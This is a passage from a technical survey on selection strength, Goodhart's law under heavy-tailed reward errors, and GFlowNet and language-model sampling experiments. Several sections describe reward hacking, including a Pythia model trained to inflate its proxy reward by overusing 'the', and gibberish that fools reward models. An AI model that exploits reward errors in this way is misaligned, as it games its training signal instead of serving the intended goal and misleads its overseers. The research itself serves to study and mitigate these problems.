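The weak point is B. It can be estimated on held-out test cases, but theoretical bounds tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error to about 16% when the actual error is about 1.8%. If these were values of k in the uniform example, the loose bound would justify 0.8 bits of selection, while the true error would justify 2.4 bits. Gillen also concedes that the scheme limits capability and that developers will be tempted to bypass the limit. The scheme is hardest to apply to a uniform reference over plans, where a tight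 bound is hard to get and finding a useful plan takes a lot of selection. Gillen therefore prefers a model of human behavior as the reference.

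## Heavy-tailed errors in the reward: proofs and measured tails

The sampler works with a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is an error. Whether selection raises mostly V or mostly X depends largely on the tail of X. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish weak failure, where further optimization doesn't help the true goal, from strong failure, where it does harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, related the tail to KL divergence, and so to average selection bits.

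### A huge reward for almost no bits

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, with a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then reaches any average reward one cares to name, at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build it, pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. Those outputs alone contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward. The cost in nats is at most about

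(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

With a heavy tail, −ln P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as the threshold rises.

Take a reward that is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability t^(−2), a power law with tail index 2. One reference draw in a trillion exceeds a million. A policy that raises this to one draw in 10,000 adds at least 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 to the average reward, which was 2 before. (The exact gain is about 200, because rewards above a million average two million.) The cost is

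0.0001 · log2(10^8) + 0.9999 · log2(0.9999) ≈ 0.0025 bits

Moving the threshold to a billion and the probability to one in 10 million gives the same gain for 0.0000035 bits.

A divergence this small barely changes the true value. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, then 0.0025 bits can shift its average by at most 0.06. The authors call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when the proxy rises sharply but the true value ends up no higher than the reference's, though the name suggests something worse than the theorem proves.

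The result also applies to language models. A model builds a text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy that picks each token with the right conditional probability can produce any distribution over finished texts.

These results concern a policy constructed around the outputs that score above a million, and a reward-proportional sampler behaves differently. On the same reward, the sampler with β = 1 exceeds a million once in a million draws, while the constructed policy does so once in 10,000. The sampler uses 0.44 bits because it also shifts ordinary outputs, raising the median reward from 1.41 to 2. The theorem doesn't show that training would find the constructed policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow without limit under a KL penalty, in which case V may grow as well.

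They did deliberately produce the failure once, by training the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model's score stood in for the true value, and the error was a heavy-tailed term based on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, the word dominated the completions and the proxy reward passed a billion. The result depends on the training settings, and clipping the reward would have prevented it.

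### Light-tailed errors waste bits

With a light-tailed reward, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward. A light tail makes the average of exp(λU) finite for some positive λ, so the lower bound on the divergence needed to move an average applies. For a normal reward with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ·√(2·KL).

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true value at the optimum grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The optimum is an exponential tilt, which tilts independent V and X separately, so the true value ends up exactly where it would with a perfect reward at the same β. However, the error uses up divergence. If V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3, nine tenths of the selection bits go to the error. A sampler with 10 average bits then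 raises V by 1.18, compared with 3.72 for a perfect reward at the same number of bits.

The theorem requires somewhat more than a light-tailed error. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x) is light-tailed, but the tilt exists only for β below 1. If V is normal with standard deviation 1, the gain in true value therefore stays below 1.

### Keeping only high scorers

The split between heavy and light tails appears under thresholding as well as under KL penalties. Thresholding keeps every output whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t and discards the rest, as a quantilizer does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X is independent of V, has a well-behaved heavy tail, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to the reference average as t rises. If the tail of X eventually falls faster than any exponential, the average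 true value instead grows without limit.

An output with true value v survives the threshold t only if its error exceeds t − v. Under a power law with index 2 and a threshold of 1,000, an output with a true value of 10 is only 2% more likely to survive than one with a true value of 0, because the tail is so flat there. Under a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 10, raising the true value from 0 to 1 makes survival about 15,000 times more likely.

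At equal bits, the gain in true value depends heavily on the error's tail. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and we keep the top millionth of outputs, which is 20 bits of selection. The average true value rises by 3.5 if the error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, but by only 0.002 if the error follows the power law with index 2. With the same power-law error, 6.6 bits of selection gives a gain of 0.2, so the last 13 bits remove nearly all of the gain.

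Best-of-n behaves similarly in simulations. Kwa and colleagues drew V from a normal distribution or a slightly wider-tailed one, scaled so that V usually varied twice as much as X, and tested n up to 65,536. With a normal error, V kept rising. In five of six combinations with a heavy-tailed error of finite variance, V began to fall when n reached about 100 to 1,000, or 5 to 8.5 average selection bits. In the sixth, V peaked at a much larger n. With a Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, V never rose noticeably.

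### What the sampler itself does

Now let V and X be independent and never negative, and let the sampler draw outputs in proportion to U^β. Write E[·] for an average under the reference distribution. The sampler's average true value is E[V·U^β] / E[U^β], so

gain in V = ( E[V·U^β] − E[V]·E[U^β] ) / E[U^β]

At β = 1 the numerator is E[V²] + E[V]·E[X] − E[V]² − E[V]·E[X]. The terms with X cancel, which leaves

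gain in V = Var(V) / ( E[X] + E[V] )

Only the error's mean matters, however heavy its tail, because weighting by V + X mixes two simpler samplers. With probability E[X] / (E[X] + E[V]), the draw comes from a sampler that weights outputs by error alone, which leaves the distribution of V unchanged. Otherwise, it comes from one that weights them by true value alone. A few enormous errors can dominate the error-weighted draws, but they make those draws more frequent only by raising E[X].

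At β = 2 the same calculation gives

gain in V = ( 2·E[X]·Var(V) + E[V³] − E[V]·E[V²] ) / E[U²]

The numerator still contains only the average of X, but the denominator contains its mean square. If the variance of X is infinite, the denominator is too, and the gain vanishes. Strictly, no sampler exists in that case. One can cap the error, which restores the sampler, and watch the gain shrink as the cap rises. The table does this for a V with an exponential distribution and an average of 1, and for an error that follows a power law with index 1.5, whose average is 3:

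| Error | Gain in V at β = 1 | Gain in V at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 3 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Power law, capped at 100 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Power law, capped at 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Power law, capped at 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

Doubling the exponent from β = 1 to β = 2 more than doubles the gain when the error is constant, but removes 99% of the gain with the highest cap (last row). In that row, average selection rises from about 1 bit to 24 bits, and the extra 23 bits almost entirely select for large errors. For a power-law error with tail index α and a light-tailed V, the gain collapses once β reaches α, which is also where the sampling distribution stops existing without a cap.

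The number of bits alone therefore does not predict the damage from errors in the reward. Twenty bits of optimization can raise the true value by 3.5 standard deviations or by almost nothing, and a constructed policy can inflate the proxy a hundredfold with only a few thousandths of a bit.

### A divergence that registers rare jackpots

The constructed policy's average bits are close to zero, but its worst-case bits are 26.6. Its Rényi divergence of order 2 is also large, at 13.3 bits whether the threshold is a million or a billion.

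Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out what happens if a developer limits a Rényi divergence of order above 1 in place of the KL divergence. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each output by

(U − s)^(1/(order − 1))

where U exceeds some cutoff s, and drops the output otherwise. At order 2 the weights are linear in the reward, so the best policy is the exponent-1 sampler applied to the reward above a cutoff. An order of 1.5 gives exponent 2. Plain proportional sampling thus answers to a stricter penalty than the exponential tilt does, which fits its robustness in the table.

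The same paper proves that such a limit keeps the average reward finite for tails as heavy as exp(−x^θ), for any positive θ. For power laws, which have even heavier tails, a limit of order 2 caps the gain as long as the reward has finite variance.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) call linear weighting pessimistic and exponential weighting optimistic, and propose moving between them for each prompt based on an estimate of the tail. Their rewards are bounded, and they use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense, to mean that many responses have rewards close to the maximum.

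### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring theorems about light tails assume that the error is independent of the true value, V, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real rewards seem to violate this. The obvious weaker assumptions are not enough. In their counterexample, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward is then right on average at every true value. But very high rewards come almost entirely from outputs with middling true values and large positive errors, so the average true value of outputs above a reward threshold tends to zero as the threshold rises.

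*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers two cases in which V and X are not independent. If V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, the true value still grows without limit. If V has the smaller variance, the true value can fall, because an exponential tilt changes the average of V by β·(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)). This change is negative if, for example, V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5. More selection then steadily lowers the true value, even though neither variable has a heavy tail.

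In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, large errors occur mainly where the true value is small. V is exponential, X follows a power law, and the true value of the survivors falls toward zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. They find that it falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. This dependence on the tail index, which sounds paradoxical, disappears when strong selection is measured in bits. The average true value of the survivors is roughly the fraction of outputs that survive, so under strong selection each further bit halves it.

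Real reward models show a dependence much like the one in the counterexample. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but in 71% of cases wrong answers had both the lower average and the larger variance. If the scores are normal, the top-scoring of n responses in those cases will almost certainly be wrong once n is large enough, because the highest scores come from the wider distribution.

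The same pattern limits an exponential tilt. With normal scores, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp( β·(μc − μw) − β²·(σw² − σc²)/2 )

where μ and σ² are the averages and variances of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. For one reward model on grade-school arithmetic, Yano and colleagues report averages of 4.2 and 1.1 and variances of 1.9 and 5.3. Putting these into the formula gives a best β of 0.91, which multiplies the odds by 4.1. Above 1.82 the sampler does worse than the reference, and at β = 3 it divides the odds by about 400. The measured scores lean to the left, with thinner upper tails than a normal distribution, so the real decline probably starts later.

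Dependence of this kind is also how Kwa and colleagues explain why trained models can lose true performance under rewards that look light-tailed.

### Measured tails

To test whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. One model had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. The smaller model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, a more realistic reference distribution than random tokens, and those scores looked roughly normal.

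Extremely rare outputs seldom appear in random samples, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, about 2.57 above the Llama model's average, but its log-probability under that model was −1,340 nats. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the Llama model of 13.35 nats, or 19 bits. Keeping only the best of every 630,000 ordinary outputs would produce the same divergence. To raise average reward by one unit with a divergence of a tenth of a nat, a sequence that improbable would need a score above 13,000.

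Newer measurements also give little evidence of heavy tails. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models reward scores as a mixture of normal distributions and reports evidence that this is reasonable. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) drew 5,000 continuations for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Yano and colleagues fitted several distributions to the scores of a small set of problems. For the correct answers under one reward model, a skewed normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 74% of cases, and a skewed version of Student's t, which allows heavy tails, passed in 81%. That gap is too small to establish a heavy tail, especially because the test measures fit across the whole distribution.

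Sampling can rule out very heavy tails much more easily than mildly heavy ones. A standard method uses the samples above a high threshold to estimate a shape number, which is 0 for an exponential or normal tail and 1/α for a power law with index α. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error as (1 + shape)/√n, where n is the number of samples above the threshold. The top 1% of 30,000 samples is 300, so the standard error is about 0.06. That is small enough to detect an index of 2 (shape 0.5), but not to distinguish an index of 10 (shape 0.1) from a light tail. A tail with index 10 is still heavy enough for the theorem, though the constructed policy would need far rarer outputs.

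A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so some text has the highest reward and no tail is strictly heavy. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to large enough values. They could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and later work has found much larger errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scores at 33.6 to 43.8 on average, against 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. These scores show that samples from a realistic reference can miss the worst errors entirely, because an ordinary language model would almost never write such text. For the same reason, the scores do not make the tail heavy under that reference.

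### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward rules out the constructed policy. If every reward is between 0 and 1, moving a probability of 0.0001 can add at most 0.0001 to the average. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) bounds the reward by passing the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the response to the reference. Bounding the reward also limits worst-case selection bits. In an exact tilt with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, no output can become more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely, which is 14.4 bits.

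The bound has to apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average reward instead is worse, because a policy can then get close to the maximum by producing rare, enormous rewards while the KL penalty pushes everything else back toward the reference. They suspect that holding the divergence at a fixed target is also risky. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Once those errors are very large, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces the reward much less than exploiting errors less often does.

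If a developer clips rewards at a ceiling, all outputs above it tie, and raising β turns the sampler into a quantilizer that keeps everything above the ceiling. With a heavy-tailed error, a very high ceiling therefore leaves the true value close to the reference average, while a low ceiling makes good and excellent outputs indistinguishable by reward.

Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and limit a Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on rewards raised to powers of 6 to 10, which keeps the ranking but makes the tail heavy. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but it rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. All the runs used the same penalty weight, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may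 come from a stronger penalty and not from its different shape.

Bounding the reward introduces its own error when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns have heavy tails, and clipped rewards penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

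## Experiments with generative flow networks

The formulas for selection bits describe a sampler that matches its target exactly. GFlowNets are neural networks that sample objects by building them step by step. Researchers can check how closely these networks match the target, because they can choose the reward and write the target down. GFlowNet papers report average rewards, similarity scores and counts of good objects instead of bits, but some of the test problems are simple enough to calculate or bound the bits by hand.

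### The trajectory balance loss

Most of these experiments use a training method called trajectory balance. The network has a forward policy, which chooses the next construction step, and a backward policy, which gives probabilities for the step that came before. It also learns a single number Z, its estimate of the total flow. For a path τ that ends at the object x, the condition is

Z · P_F(τ) = R(x)^β · P_B(τ | x)

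Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the path, and P_B(τ | x) is the product of the backward probabilities. The left side is the flow along the path, and the right side is the path's share of the reward. In the earlier example of three molecules, each with reward 1, Z is 3. The path to AB through A has a forward probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so its flow is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Two paths lead to AB, each with a backward probability of 1/2, so the right side is also 1/2.

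If the condition holds for every path, adding it up over all the paths to x gives Z · p(x) = R(x)^β, because the backward probabilities add up to 1. The network then samples x in proportion to R(x)^β. Training minimizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

loss = ( log Z + log P_F(τ) − β·log R(x) − log P_B(τ | x) )²

Since β multiplies log R, a steep reward makes the errors larger. Suppose two molecules have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. The network has to make the better one 1.8 times as likely at β = 1, but about 150 million times as likely at β = 32. Until it does, a few paths with huge squared errors can dominate each update.

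The estimate of Z also becomes less stable as β rises. Suppose the network has found 1,000 molecules with reward 0.9 and then finds one with reward 1. At β = 1, this raises the known total by 0.1%. At β = 100, it multiplies the total by 39, which changes the error on every path at once. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, note that trajectory balance trains inefficiently while its estimate of log Z is inaccurate.

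*Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested an extreme exponent, β = 5,000, on designing short DNA and RNA sequences. The loss of an ordinary GFlowNet trained at that exponent was extremely unstable.

### A million molecules at 0.9

The earlier example from *QGFN*, with a million molecules at reward 0.9 and a dozen at reward 1, shows how large an exponent can be and still select very little. With a uniform reference, the exact sampler gives:

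| β | Draws that go to the top dozen | Average selection bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 75,000 | 0.0000001 |
| 32 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 31% | 4.2 |
| 200 | 99.99% | 16.3 |

*QGFN* uses an exponent of 32 in its molecule experiments. That exponent would have almost no effect here, but it may have a much larger effect in the real task, where rewards vary more widely.

In that task, the network joins up to nine fragments from a library of 72, and the reward is a model's prediction of how well the molecule binds to a protein called sEH. There are about 10^100 possible molecules, so a sampler that always returned the same one would have

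log2(10^100) = 100 × 3.32 = 332 average selection bits

If a million molecules tied for the highest reward, raising β could give at most 312 bits of optimization. *QGFN* does not report how many molecules have each level of reward, so the number of bits at β = 32 is unknown.

### One network for many exponents

One way around the instability is to train a single network on a range of exponents, so that it can learn from the easy ones and extend to the steep ones. Kim and colleagues give β to the network as an input and also use it to set the temperature of each construction step, through a learned function. They tested this on a three-dimensional grid of 32,768 cells, where they could compare the sampler with its target. The ordinary networks had a separate training run for each β, while the others trained on exponents between 1 and 3. The table gives the L1 distance, a measure of the absolute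 differences in probability, in units of 0.00001:

| Network | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.69 | 2.48 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.36 |
| β as an input only | 3.62 | 2.47 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| β sets the step temperature only | 3.93 | 2.78 | 2.13 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| Both | 3.61 | 2.38 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.96 |

The ordinary network failed to match its target distribution at β = 3, a very modest exponent. On a four-dimensional grid, it matched the target at β = 3 but failed at β = 4. Setting only the step temperature was stable but less accurate at low exponents because, as with language models, applying a temperature to each step is not the same as applying an exponent to whole objects.

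Kim and colleagues also counted the distinct high-reward objects found during training on four biochemical tasks. The network trained on a range of exponents found more than the ordinary network on all four. On two of the tasks, they also varied the ordinary network's fixed exponent, and it found fewer at every setting. Moving gradually from low to high exponents worked better than sampling them uniformly, while the reverse order started fast and then fell behind.

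These exponents are hard to compare with those in other papers. In all four tasks, the reward is already the original score raised to an exponent between 3 and 8, and β multiplies that exponent. A β of 3 on the RNA task is therefore an exponent of 24 on the original score.

### Greedier steps at the same exponent

*QGFN* makes the individual steps greedier without changing the exponent. It trains a second network alongside the GFlowNet to predict the average reward that follows each possible step. The sampler can then take the step with the highest predicted reward some of the time, or discard steps with low predictions and use the GFlowNet to choose among the rest. Users can adjust the greediness after training.

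In the molecule task, *QGFN* compares 1,000 samples from each method and averages the results over five training runs. Similarity is the average Tanimoto similarity between pairs of molecules. Two molecules with the same structural features have a Tanimoto similarity of 1, so a lower average means more diversity.

| Sampler | Mean reward | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance, β = 32 | 0.780 | 0.545 |
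| Kim and colleagues' method, β = 78 | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| Best-predicted step 40% of the time | 0.950 | 0.551 |
| Only the top 7% of steps | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| Only steps within 1.4% of the best prediction | 0.969 | 0.514 |

The last variant has a much higher average reward than the baseline and slightly more diverse samples. The gain in reward does not require joint training. When the experimenters added the prediction network to a GFlowNet trained without it, the mean reward rose from 0.780 to 0.953 and the similarity stayed at 0.545.

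Greedier steps can do this because, as with the two doors, many of a GFlowNet's draws come from branches full of mediocre molecules. The GFlowNet would have favored some of the discarded steps, giving them an average probability of 0.035, about 13 times what a uniform choice would give, but these steps led to much lower rewards. Discarding them left many good branches open because each state offers about 100 to 1,000 steps. With only five possible steps, as in the RNA task, discarding a fixed share did harm.

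Raising the exponent β increased the average reward, but beyond some point the number of distinct high-reward molecules among 1,000 samples collapsed. The samples became more varied with moderate increases in β, then more similar as it rose further. The greedier samplers also lost diversity at high β, but they reached good rewards at lower exponents.

Kim and colleagues' method did poorly in the *QGFN* comparison but succeeded in their own paper, where the tasks are far smaller, with ceilings of roughly 16 to 28 bits instead of 332. *QGFN* also queried the network at β = 78 after training it on exponents between 1 and 64, and chose that value to keep similarity near a set threshold.

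The mean rewards in the table are not enough to show whether the baseline matches its target distribution. At β = 32, a molecule with reward 0.969 should be (0.969/0.780)^32, or about 1,000, times as likely as one with reward 0.780. If the baseline matches its target, low-reward molecules must vastly outnumber high-reward ones. Otherwise, the network selects less strongly than its exponent calls for.

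For another task in *QGFN*, we can at least put an upper limit on the bits. The network generates a sequence of 120 zeros and ones, and the reward is exp(1 − d/120), where d is the number of edits between that sequence and the nearest of 60 reference sequences. The reward exponent is 3.

1. The highest log-reward is 1, at d = 0.
2. A random sequence differs from any given reference in 60 places on average, so the average of d is at most 60 and the average log-reward is at least 0.5.
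3. The earlier limit on worst-case bits, 1.44 · β · (highest r − average r), therefore gives at most 1.44 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.2 bits.

The exact sampler therefore makes no sequence more than 4.5 times as likely as a uniform draw does. If selection in this task is strong, almost all of it must come from the greedier steps or from departures from the target distribution.

### Ranks in place of rewards

Chen and Mauch (2023) object in *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* that the best exponent β depends on the shape of the reward. If β is too small, even a perfect sampler often draws mediocre objects. If β is too large, the network receives almost no reward early in training, so it has little to guide its search. Their method requires only comparisons of which of two objects is better. It learns its own reward, R̂, by pushing R̂(x) / (R̂(x) + R̂(y)) toward 1 whenever x is better than y.

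Chen and Mauch show that if no two objects tie and the learned reward R̂ must lie between 1/γ and 1, the best R̂ rises by the same factor from each rank to the next. Log R̂ is then linear in rank, so the sampler is an exponential tilt of percentile rank with β = ln γ. Training also pushes γ upward, which gradually makes the sampler more selective. The bits increase slowly. With many objects, γ = 22,000 corresponds to only 1.9 average selection bits, and squaring a large γ adds about one more. They note that practical training puts more weight near the top than this calculation predicts.

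Their grid experiment has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and three levels of reward: 144 cells have R0 + 2.5, another 880 have R0 + 0.5, and the remaining 3,072 have R0. That is enough to calculate the bits exactly at β = 1. For R0 = 0.1:

1. The total reward is 144 × 2.6 + 880 × 0.6 + 3,072 × 0.1 = 1,209.6, an average of 0.295 per cell.
2. The three groups get 31.0%, 43.7% and 25.4% of the draws.
3. Their probabilities are 8.80, 2.03 and 0.339 times the uniform ones, or 3.14, 1.02 and −1.56 bits.
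4. The average is 0.310 × 3.14 + 0.437 × 1.02 − 0.254 × 1.56 = 1.0 bit.

With R0 = 1 the same exponent gives 0.09 bits, and with R0 = 0.001 it gives 2.4 bits. The upper limit is log2(4,096/144), or 4.8 bits. In the experiment, ordinary trajectory balance was sensitive to R0, because a low value makes the distant good regions hard to find and a high value makes the sampler waste draws. The order-preserving version does not depend on R0. It found all four of the best regions, ignored the second-best cells, and visited the fewest distinct cells, so its target was close to the upper limit by the end.

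### Three exponents, two ways of training

Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, change the balance condition. Their α-GFN weights each forward step by α and each backward step by 1 − α, whereas the ordinary loss in effect weights both by 0.5. (This α is unrelated to the tail index.) A larger α makes the policy concentrate sooner on steps that look good. The final target stays the same if every object takes the same number of steps, because the extra factor is then the same for every path and the learned flows can absorb it. The target can change if the number of steps varies, so the researchers return α to 0.5 toward the end of training.

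They tested the method at reward exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 on a task where the network assembles sets of a fixed size. Each set's reward is the product of its elements' rewards. The table gives the number of distinct sets the network found with a reward above 700,000 in the largest version of the task, averaged over five runs. Detailed balance checks the flow at each step instead of over whole paths, and its forward-looking version also uses the rewards of unfinished sets.

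| Training loss | Version | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Detailed balance | α-GFN | 75 | 356 | 8,727 |
| Forward-looking detailed balance | Ordinary | 0.8 | 248 | 12,932 |
| Forward-looking detailed balance | α-GFN | 57 | 2,239 | 19,088 |
| Trajectory balance | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Trajectory balance | α-GFN | 0.4 | 592 | 58 |

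Networks trained with a higher exponent usually found many more good sets, but the training method mattered just as much. At exponent 2, all six networks have the same target distribution, but their counts of good sets range from 0.2 to 19,088, so they cannot all be close to that target.

Rank correlation between reward and sampling probability, a common check on training, doesn't reveal whether a network finds good sets. Ordinary trajectory balance scored 0.991 at exponent 2 but found almost no good sets, while the ordinary forward-looking network scored only 0.797 but found nearly 13,000. The 1,000 test sets came from an untrained network, so the correlation mostly measures the fit on typical sets.

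These counts are also a poor measure of diversity, because two sets count separately even if they differ in only one element. At exponent 1, the average similarity among the 1,000 best sets rose from 0.74 to 0.87 with α-GFN under trajectory balance, and from 0.76 to 0.88 under detailed balance. This is a clear loss of variety, although Chen and colleagues call the increase slight.

The molecule task, with an exponent of 4, gives better evidence that greedier training need not reduce diversity. A molecule counts only if it differs enough from those already found. With the forward-looking loss, greedier training raised the count from 9 to 25 and lowered similarity from 0.61 to 0.50. With trajectory balance, it raised the count negligibly, from 38.4 to 40.2.

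### More or less selection than the target

A trained sampler can apply more selection than its formula implies, or less. Let q be the distribution that the network actually produces. The identity behind the least-disturbance result gives

KL(q‖p0) = KL(pβ‖p0) + KL(q‖pβ) + β · (average r under q − average r under pβ)

The first term on the right is the selection that the formula predicts. The second is the network's distance from its target, which is never negative. The third is negative if the network gets lower log-rewards than the target would, and it can outweigh the second.

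If a sampler on Chen and Mauch's grid should spread its draws evenly over the four best regions but finds only one, its average reward still matches the target exactly, but its average selection rises from 4.8 to 6.8 bits. The 2 extra bits reduce variety without raising the reward. A network that never finds any of the best regions has fewer bits of selection and lower rewards than the target.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out how far a low loss limits such errors. For trajectory balance, let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the two sides, measured over the training paths. Their theorem then implies

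KL(q‖pβ) + KL(pβ‖q) ≤ 2 · δ · √C

in nats. The coverage factor C measures how badly training neglects the paths on which the network and the target disagree. It is at least 1, and it is large if training seldom visits those paths. With δ = 0.1 and C = 1, the two divergences add up to at most 0.2 nats, or 0.3 bits. With C = 10,000, the limit is 20 nats, or 29 bits, which guarantees very little. A network that has missed a whole region can have a tiny measured loss, because its training paths hardly ever go there.

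More training does not always close the gap either. In the error bound that Hu and colleagues derive, one part shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps, but another part does not shrink because it reflects what the network cannot represent. They acknowledge that their assumptions about coverage and the geometry of training still need checking for neural networks.

*Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows the coverage problem on a target made of two rings. An ordinary GFlowNet that mixed in some random steps kept sampling a region it had already learned and underrepresented the more distant one. Random steps rarely reach a distant region, so missing it hardly affects the loss.

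Their remedy compares Z · p(x), the reward implied by the network's own sampling, with the true reward. A second GFlowNet searches for objects whose implied reward is too low (below one fifth of the true reward in several of the tests) and avoids the rest. The main network then trains on samples from both networks. On the ring and grid tasks where the researchers measured the main network's distance from its target distribution, this method reduced the distance further and faster.

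The choice of algorithm can also change the target. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues explain that PPO collapsed onto a few molecules in the original GFlowNet paper because, without a term that rewards entropy, it optimizes for the single best object, whatever the reward exponent. Their corrected version targets the reward-proportional distribution. On three small tasks, it came as close to the exact target as the standard losses did, or closer.

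### What a known reward leaves open

In experiments on grids, bit sequences and sets, the reward is correct by definition. These experiments can show whether a sampler reaches its target, misses regions or selects too strongly, but not whether it exploits errors in the reward.

The molecule tasks do use a learned reward, but the tests do not measure whether the sampler exploits errors in it. *QGFN*'s best variant has a mean reward of 0.969 according to the same binding model that it trained on. Some of the gain over 0.780 could come from molecules that the model overrates, and the published scores cannot separate those from molecules that bind well. Dall'Antonia and colleagues report about ten times as many promising antimicrobial peptides as rival methods found, but they count a peptide as promising if the classifier that supplies the reward gives it at least a 95% chance of being active.

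An experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to checking a learned reward against real scores. They trained networks only on the lower-scoring half of a collection of short DNA sequences, whose scores come from laboratory measurements of binding, and then sampled at exponents far above the training range. The networks had to extrapolate to better sequences, so their implied reward for those sequences was a learned proxy. The samples' real scores exceeded those in the training data and remained high at large exponents. Ordinary GFlowNets trained directly at those exponents did worse. In this experiment, stronger selection on a learned score did improve the real one, though the space has only 65,536 sequences, which limits selection to 16 bits.

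## Experiments with language models

The same trajectory balance loss can train a language model, even though a language model can write far more texts than there are short DNA sequences. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to train models on mathematics and programming problems. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and select among its answers. Both approaches aim at an exponential tilt. In several of the selection experiments, true quality peaked and fell within about 12 bits.

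### Training toward the tilt

A model writes text from left to right, so each text has only one construction route and every backward probability in the loss is 1. A uniform reference would be useless here, because almost all strings are gibberish. Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply the exponentiated reward by the original model's probability, which makes the target the tilt of p0. Writing q for the model in training, the loss for an answer y is

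loss = ( log Z + log q(y) − β·r(y) − log p0(y) )²

Each question has its own Z, which a small network estimates from the question.

The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The model writes eight answers to each question, and the method rescales their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If half of the answers are correct, the rescaled rewards are about +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. This gap of about 2 widens when the split is less even. With β = 15, the main setting, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more than a trillion.

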